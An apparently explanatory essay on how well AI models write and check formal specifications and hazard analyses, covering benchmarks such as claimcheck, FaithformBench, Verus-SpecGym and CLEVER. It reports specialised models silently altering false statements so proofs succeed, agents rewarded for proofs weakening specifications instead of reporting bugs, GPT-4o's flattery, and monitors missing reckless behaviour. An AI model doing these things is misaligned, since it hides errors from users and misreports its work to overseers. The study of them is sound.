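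The claimcheck tool uses two models to check whether a specification matches a request. One translates the specification back into English without seeing the request, and the other compares this translation with the request without seeing the specification. The tool splits the work because a model that sees both tends to read the request into the specification. In the sorting example, the translation would mention only the increasing order, so the second model could notice that the requirement to keep the same items is missing.

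Amster and colleagues tested the tool on 3,234 pairs, each made up of a request in English and a specification in one of four formal languages. In 1,380 of the pairs, one side had been altered so that the two no longer matched. For example, one request was to remove the first item of a list, but the specification described removing the last. The researchers also rewrote many of the matching specifications without changing their meaning, so that a model could not score well just by spotting edits.

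Each method's score was the average of the share of matching pairs it accepted and the share of mismatches it caught. A single model shown both texts scored 80 to 84%, depending on the language, and claimcheck scored 88 to 93%. Part of claimcheck's lead came from its instructions, which included a list of harmless rewrites and common errors. When the single model had the same list, the lead shrank to 4 to 6 percentage points. Hiding the request from the translating model raised the share of mismatches claimcheck caught by 6 to 9 percentage points.

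Most of claimcheck's gain came from rejecting fewer good specifications, an error that matters less than missing a mismatch to someone who will rely on the proof. In Lean, claimcheck caught 88% of the mismatches, while the single model with the list caught 96%. The strongest judge model tested, Gemini 3.7 Flash, scored 91 to 95% without the extra step, and adding a version of that step raised its score by less than four points.

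A model can also hide a mistake in the request by correcting it without saying so. Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) measured this in *FaithformBench*. They took 12,784 steps from correct mathematical solutions and made a false version of each. Eight AI systems translated both versions into Lean, and a separate prover tried to prove or disprove the results. If the translation of a false step can be proved, it must have changed the step's meaning, and they call this change silent correction.

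One false step was that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right answer is 45, because 3ˣ⁺² is 9 times 3ˣ. A system called Kimina translated the false step and declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the premise is impossible and any conclusion follows from it, including 3ˣ⁺² = 51. When the step contained the correct answer, Kimina declared x to be a real number.

Four of the systems were small models trained specially for this kind of translation, and all four often corrected errors silently. On the harder problems, Goedel did this most often, though it was also the best at translating correct steps. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, did it much less. Cornish and colleagues suspect that the cause is the specialised systems' training, which rewards them for producing statements that can be proved. In a specification, such a correction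 would be harmful because the person who made the mistake would never hear about it.

*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could write complete specifications for 581 problems from the programming contest site Codeforces. Each specification has a precondition, which defines the inputs the program must handle, and a postcondition, which defines the correct outputs. The researchers tested each specification on valid inputs, invalid inputs, correct outputs and wrong outputs.

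One example is a program that finds the first position of a number in a sorted list, or returns −1 if the number isn't there. A specification that omits "sorted" accepts invalid inputs, one that omits "first" accepts wrong outputs, and one that omits the −1 case rejects a correct output. Many of the tests came from contestants, who wrote them to break one another's programs.

Gemini 3.1 Pro passed every test on 77.8% of the problems, GPT-5.3-Codex on 57.8%, Claude Opus 4.6 on 51.1%, and three open-weight models on between 21.5% and 25.5%. All six are older than today's strongest models. Writing the specification was often harder than writing the program. In Python, GPT-5.3-Codex correctly solved 153 of 187 problems for which it had written a wrong specification.

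If Agarwal and colleagues had tested only valid inputs and correct outputs, GPT-5.3-Codex would have scored 77% instead of 58%. The difference is due to specifications that allow too much. These are more dangerous than specifications that forbid too much, which usually make a correct program fail verification, leading somebody to investigate.

### Why success rates range from 2% to 99%

Reported success rates differ so widely mainly because researchers count different things as success. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) describes three "failure surfaces" where AI-written verified code can go wrong. The verifier may reject the program, it may accept the program even though the proof is unconnected to the specification, or the proof may be connected to a specification that doesn't capture what the user asked for.

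They rebuilt an earlier system in which a model writes Dafny programs, and ran it with Claude Opus 4.7 ten times on each of 164 simple problems. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs. Only 1.9% of those contained a requirement that referred to the separately written specification, and about 95% contained no requirement on the output. For that 95%, the verifier confirmed little more than that the programs were well formed and would finish.

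The remaining 3% stated a requirement without referring to the separate specification. Vempaty and colleagues point out that such a requirement can still be meaningful, so the 1.9% figure does not show that all the other proofs were empty.

The paper's own system rejects any program whose requirements don't refer to the specification. Even so, 11 to 15% of the programs it verified failed hidden tests. In the paper's example of how this can happen, a program should return the largest number in a list, but the specification requires only that the result is not negative. A program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 would therefore pass verification. Some of the failures may have other causes, such as a faulty test.

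The CLEVER benchmark is much stricter. It contains 161 short programming problems, each with a specification written by a person, and a model must prove that its own specification is equivalent to the person's. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) gave the problems to three AI agents. Over several attempts, the best agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, wrote a valid specification for 159 problems (98.8%) but proved equivalence for only 67 (41.6%).

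Much of that gap came from errors in the benchmark. The researchers concluded, largely from Claude Code's reports, that 80 of the 161 human-written specifications were wrong, and CLEVER's creators accepted all of these findings. In 15 cases, the writer had used "P and Q" instead of "if P then Q". For example, an empty list can never satisfy "the list has items and the result is the largest", but it does satisfy "if the list has items, the result is the largest". For 13 other problems, the description had more than one reasonable reading, and the agent and the person had chosen different ones.

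The 98.8% figure warrants some caution because the agent itself judged which specifications were valid, although Sosso and colleagues inspected its work. They also found that proofs were a poor way to discover the benchmark's errors, since Claude Code proved programs correct against 34 of the faulty specifications. It did so more often when the error had made the specification weaker.

| Study | Success rate | What counted as success |
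|---|---|---|
| Vempaty and colleagues | 99.1% | The verifier accepted the program |
| Vempaty and colleagues | 1.9% of accepted programs | A requirement referred to the separate specification |
| Sosso and colleagues | 98.8% | The specification was a valid reading of the request |
| Sosso and colleagues | 41.6% | The agent proved it equivalent to a person's specification |
| Agarwal and colleagues | 77.8% | The specification gave the right answer on every test |

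Formal models of existing software show the same pattern. Tolmach and Klaus report that a research team asked Claude for a formal model of part of Etcd, a distributed database. The result passed every check, but it was essentially the model from the research paper on which Etcd's protocol is based and had little to do with Etcd's own code. Such models from leading AI systems scored nearly 100% for syntax but about 46% for agreement with the code.

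Even a perfect score on tests of a program's output can be misleading. In *Beyond Type-checking*, Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026) deliberately wrote a specification that accepted every correct output in their tests and rejected every wrong one. But its precondition excluded all the inputs the program was supposed to handle, so a proof against this specification would not show anything about how the program behaves in use.

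Models are improving quickly at this task. In *AUXSPEC*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained a fairly small open model to write specifications in Lean, using test results as the reward. Training raised the share of problems on which at least one of the model's four attempts succeeded from 14.3% to 84.3%. CLEVER's faulty specifications suggest that people are not very reliable at writing down properties, and models may soon be more reliable than people at doing so for short programs.

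In all these experiments, the request already contains the property. If the city asks only that the lights for crossing traffic are never green together, even a perfect translation will not cover pedestrians.

### Proposing hazards that nobody has listed

When a model proposes hazards, researchers have no request to check its answer against, so they often compare it with an expert's list. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, gave four models the same diagram of a plant's pipes and instruments and asked each for a full HAZOP worksheet. All four worksheets scored above 86% for similarity to one that experts had prepared, but only 19 to 37% of their scenarios were valid.

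Gemini listed the most scenarios, about 34 per worksheet. At those rates, between 6 and 13 of them would be valid and the rest false alarms. The automated HAZOP program that Pasman and Rogers mention did about as badly. The models also relied heavily on procedural safeguards, such as instructions to operators. But the trial used GPT-4o and other models of about that age, so it is a poor guide to what current models can do.

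Trials of AI models in STPA have also found them unreliable without supervision. In *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used ChatGPT to analyse automatic emergency brakes and a system for managing electricity demand. They judged it inadequate without human intervention, but thought it might outperform human experts if engineers designed the collaboration carefully. In *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, Kaya, Bovell and colleagues (2025) still found weaknesses when ChatGPT and Gemini worked alone, though ChatGPT's answers were generally more comprehensive.

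The German research institute Fraunhofer IKS built a more structured tool, which it describes in *From "ChatGPT, list hazards" to reliable hazard identification*. In one small trial, the tool's hazard lists were better than those from a simple prompt and saved the experts work, but they were less complete than what experts produced alone.

Models may be most useful for the repetitive part of a hazard analysis. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) applied STPA to software that contains AI models, and found language models effective at going through STPA's checklist for each command, which covers what happens if the command is not given, or is given wrongly, at the wrong time, in the wrong order, or for too long or too short a time. Tired people tend to skip such questions, as Baybutt noted of HAZOP teams.

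A model that finds few hazards can still help if they are ones that people miss. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) makes this argument about laboratories, where someone concentrating on an experiment may not notice static electricity building up. In an invented example, a team finds 90 of a plant's 100 hazards. A model then makes 120 suggestions, of which only 30 are real hazards, but 5 of those are among the 10 that the team missed. Reviewing the suggestions at five minutes each takes the team ten hours and halves the number of missed hazards. If the team had already found all 30, the review would have taken just as long and revealed no new hazards.

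The paper treats false alarms as a minor inconvenience and missed hazards as potential catastrophes. That is often right for a single alarm, but after many false alarms, people can learn to ignore the real ones.

Who writes the first list also matters. *The Competence Shadow* (2026) considers whether a draft by an AI model ties the safety engineer to the model's first view of the problem. Engineers who begin with the model's list may spend their time correcting its entries and never ask what is missing. A team can reduce this risk by writing its own list before reading the model's. Claimcheck hides the request from the translating model for much the same reason.

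AI tools also bring their own hazards. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes an AI tool for STPA whose developers used it to analyse itself. The hazards it listed included citing a safety standard that doesn't exist, mixing in details from an earlier analysis of another system, and dropping the links between hazards and the losses they could cause. Without those links, a reviewer cannot easily see which losses the analysis doesn't cover.

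Developers can also use one AI model to search another for behaviour that no test covers. The auditing model invents situations, plays the part of a user and follows up on odd answers. A third model then reads the transcripts and scores them. Such a search could have found the emergent misalignment described earlier, but would have been less likely to find the models that misbehaved only when a request contained a particular trigger.

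The model that scores the transcripts must also be able to detect problems. Anthropic's new monitors for reckless behaviour would have missed the problem in the Mythos 5 incident.

### Deciding which hazards matter

Even if a model lists every way the junction can affect people, someone still has to decide which effects the controller must prevent. Drivers and the city may agree on every fact about a five-minute red light and still disagree about whether it is a harm. Knowing more about junctions won't settle this, because the disagreement is about values.

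One reply is that people's values are facts too, and a model can learn to predict them. A model trained on complaints and council debates could probably predict that most residents would object to a red light that is too short for an elderly person to cross. It could raise the problem before anyone was hurt, and do the same for thousands of possible settings, too many to put to a vote.

Predicting what people would accept is most useful where they would largely agree. If the model predicts that 60% of residents would accept a five-minute red light and 40% would not, somebody still has to decide whether a majority is enough, or whether the patient in a waiting ambulance should count for more. Experts also disagree, as OpenAI's clinicians did when they rated ChatGPT's answers.

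A model can also learn from the wrong evidence. GPT-4o's flattery, for example, appears to have come partly from training on users' thumbs-up ratings. Similarly, a model trained on complaints could underestimate how much the crossing matters to people who stopped trying to cross the road and never complained. Even an accurate prediction of what residents want does not give the city their consent, since nobody has asked them.

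A model can still help people express their own judgments. Lahiri (2026) argues in *Intent Formalization* that only the user can say whether a specification is right. For example, a user who asks a model to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 may want 1, 2, 3, 4, which keeps one copy of each number, or 1, 3, 4, which leaves out any number that appeared twice. The model can't work out which one the user wants from programming skill alone.

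TiCoder, a system that Lahiri describes, generates several candidate programs, finds inputs for which they give different outputs, and asks the user whether a particular output is right. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84%.

A city could use the same approach to choose properties for its junction. A model could show councillors a run in which someone is still on the road when the light turns green, and ask whether they find it acceptable. They could answer without reading any logic. But the study was small and used short programs, and weighing delays against injuries is much harder than saying which of two lists one wanted.

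TiCoder also concentrates on questions for which its candidate programs give different answers. If every candidate controller ignores pedestrians in the same way, TiCoder is unlikely to ask about them.

### One model in every role

The same difficulty arises when the code, the specification and the review all come from one model, or from several models with similar training. Agarwal and colleagues asked GPT-5.3-Codex to review specifications that it had written. It approved 49 (about 26%) of the 191 that their tests had shown to be wrong.

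Another review by the same model may add little, because it may miss the same errors. Suppose a reviewer misses 26 of 100 wrong specifications. A second reviewer with the same miss rate but independent errors would leave about 7. If the second reviewer misses the same ones as the first, all 26 remain, even though two reviews have approved each of them.

The AUXSPEC project shows how a proof can fail to catch a shared misunderstanding. Each of its specifications has two versions of the postcondition, one that states what a correct output is and one that a computer can run on tests. AI models wrote both versions, and a proof showed that the two agreed. Wang and colleagues report that experts reviewed 300 problems and found 9 in which both versions contained the same misunderstanding of the problem.

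Training can also push a model towards weak specifications. Tolmach and Klaus warn that an agent rewarded for completing proofs has an incentive to weaken the statement it is proving instead of reporting a bug. If the same agent writes the specification, nothing in the proof will reveal that it was weakened.

Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment* (Iqbal, 2026) tested five models, each from a different developer, on safety sensor readings. The models almost always noticed when a single sensor exceeded its limit, but none gave a precautionary warning when several readings were high at once and each was still below its own limit. Engineers who study one part at a time overlook combinations in the same way. All five models evidently shared this weakness, though they were older models,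 such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1.

In the CLEVER study, models from different companies agreed on errors that CLEVER's makers confirmed, so the agreement was not a shared mistake. The researchers' final list, based on Claude Code's runs, contained 81 problems with a faulty specification or supporting definition. For 77 of these, at least one of the other two agents, which used GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, also found the benchmark at fault. But this large overlap is poor evidence that few errors remain, because estimating the number of missed errors from two lists is unreliable when both reviewers tend to miss the same things.

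The information each model is given may matter more than who made it. When Amster and colleagues used Gemini 3.7 Flash for both of claimcheck's steps, the score changed by at most 1.1 points. They tested this only on errors they already knew about, so the result does not rule out blind spots that affect every step.

Evidence from outside the models is therefore especially valuable. Codeforces contestants wrote their tests to break real programs, before any of the models wrote a specification. Philipp discovered the swapped items in his agent's SSH program only when he connected it to software other people had written. For the junction, a city could ask elderly residents to describe their worst crossings before showing them the specification or any list made by a model.
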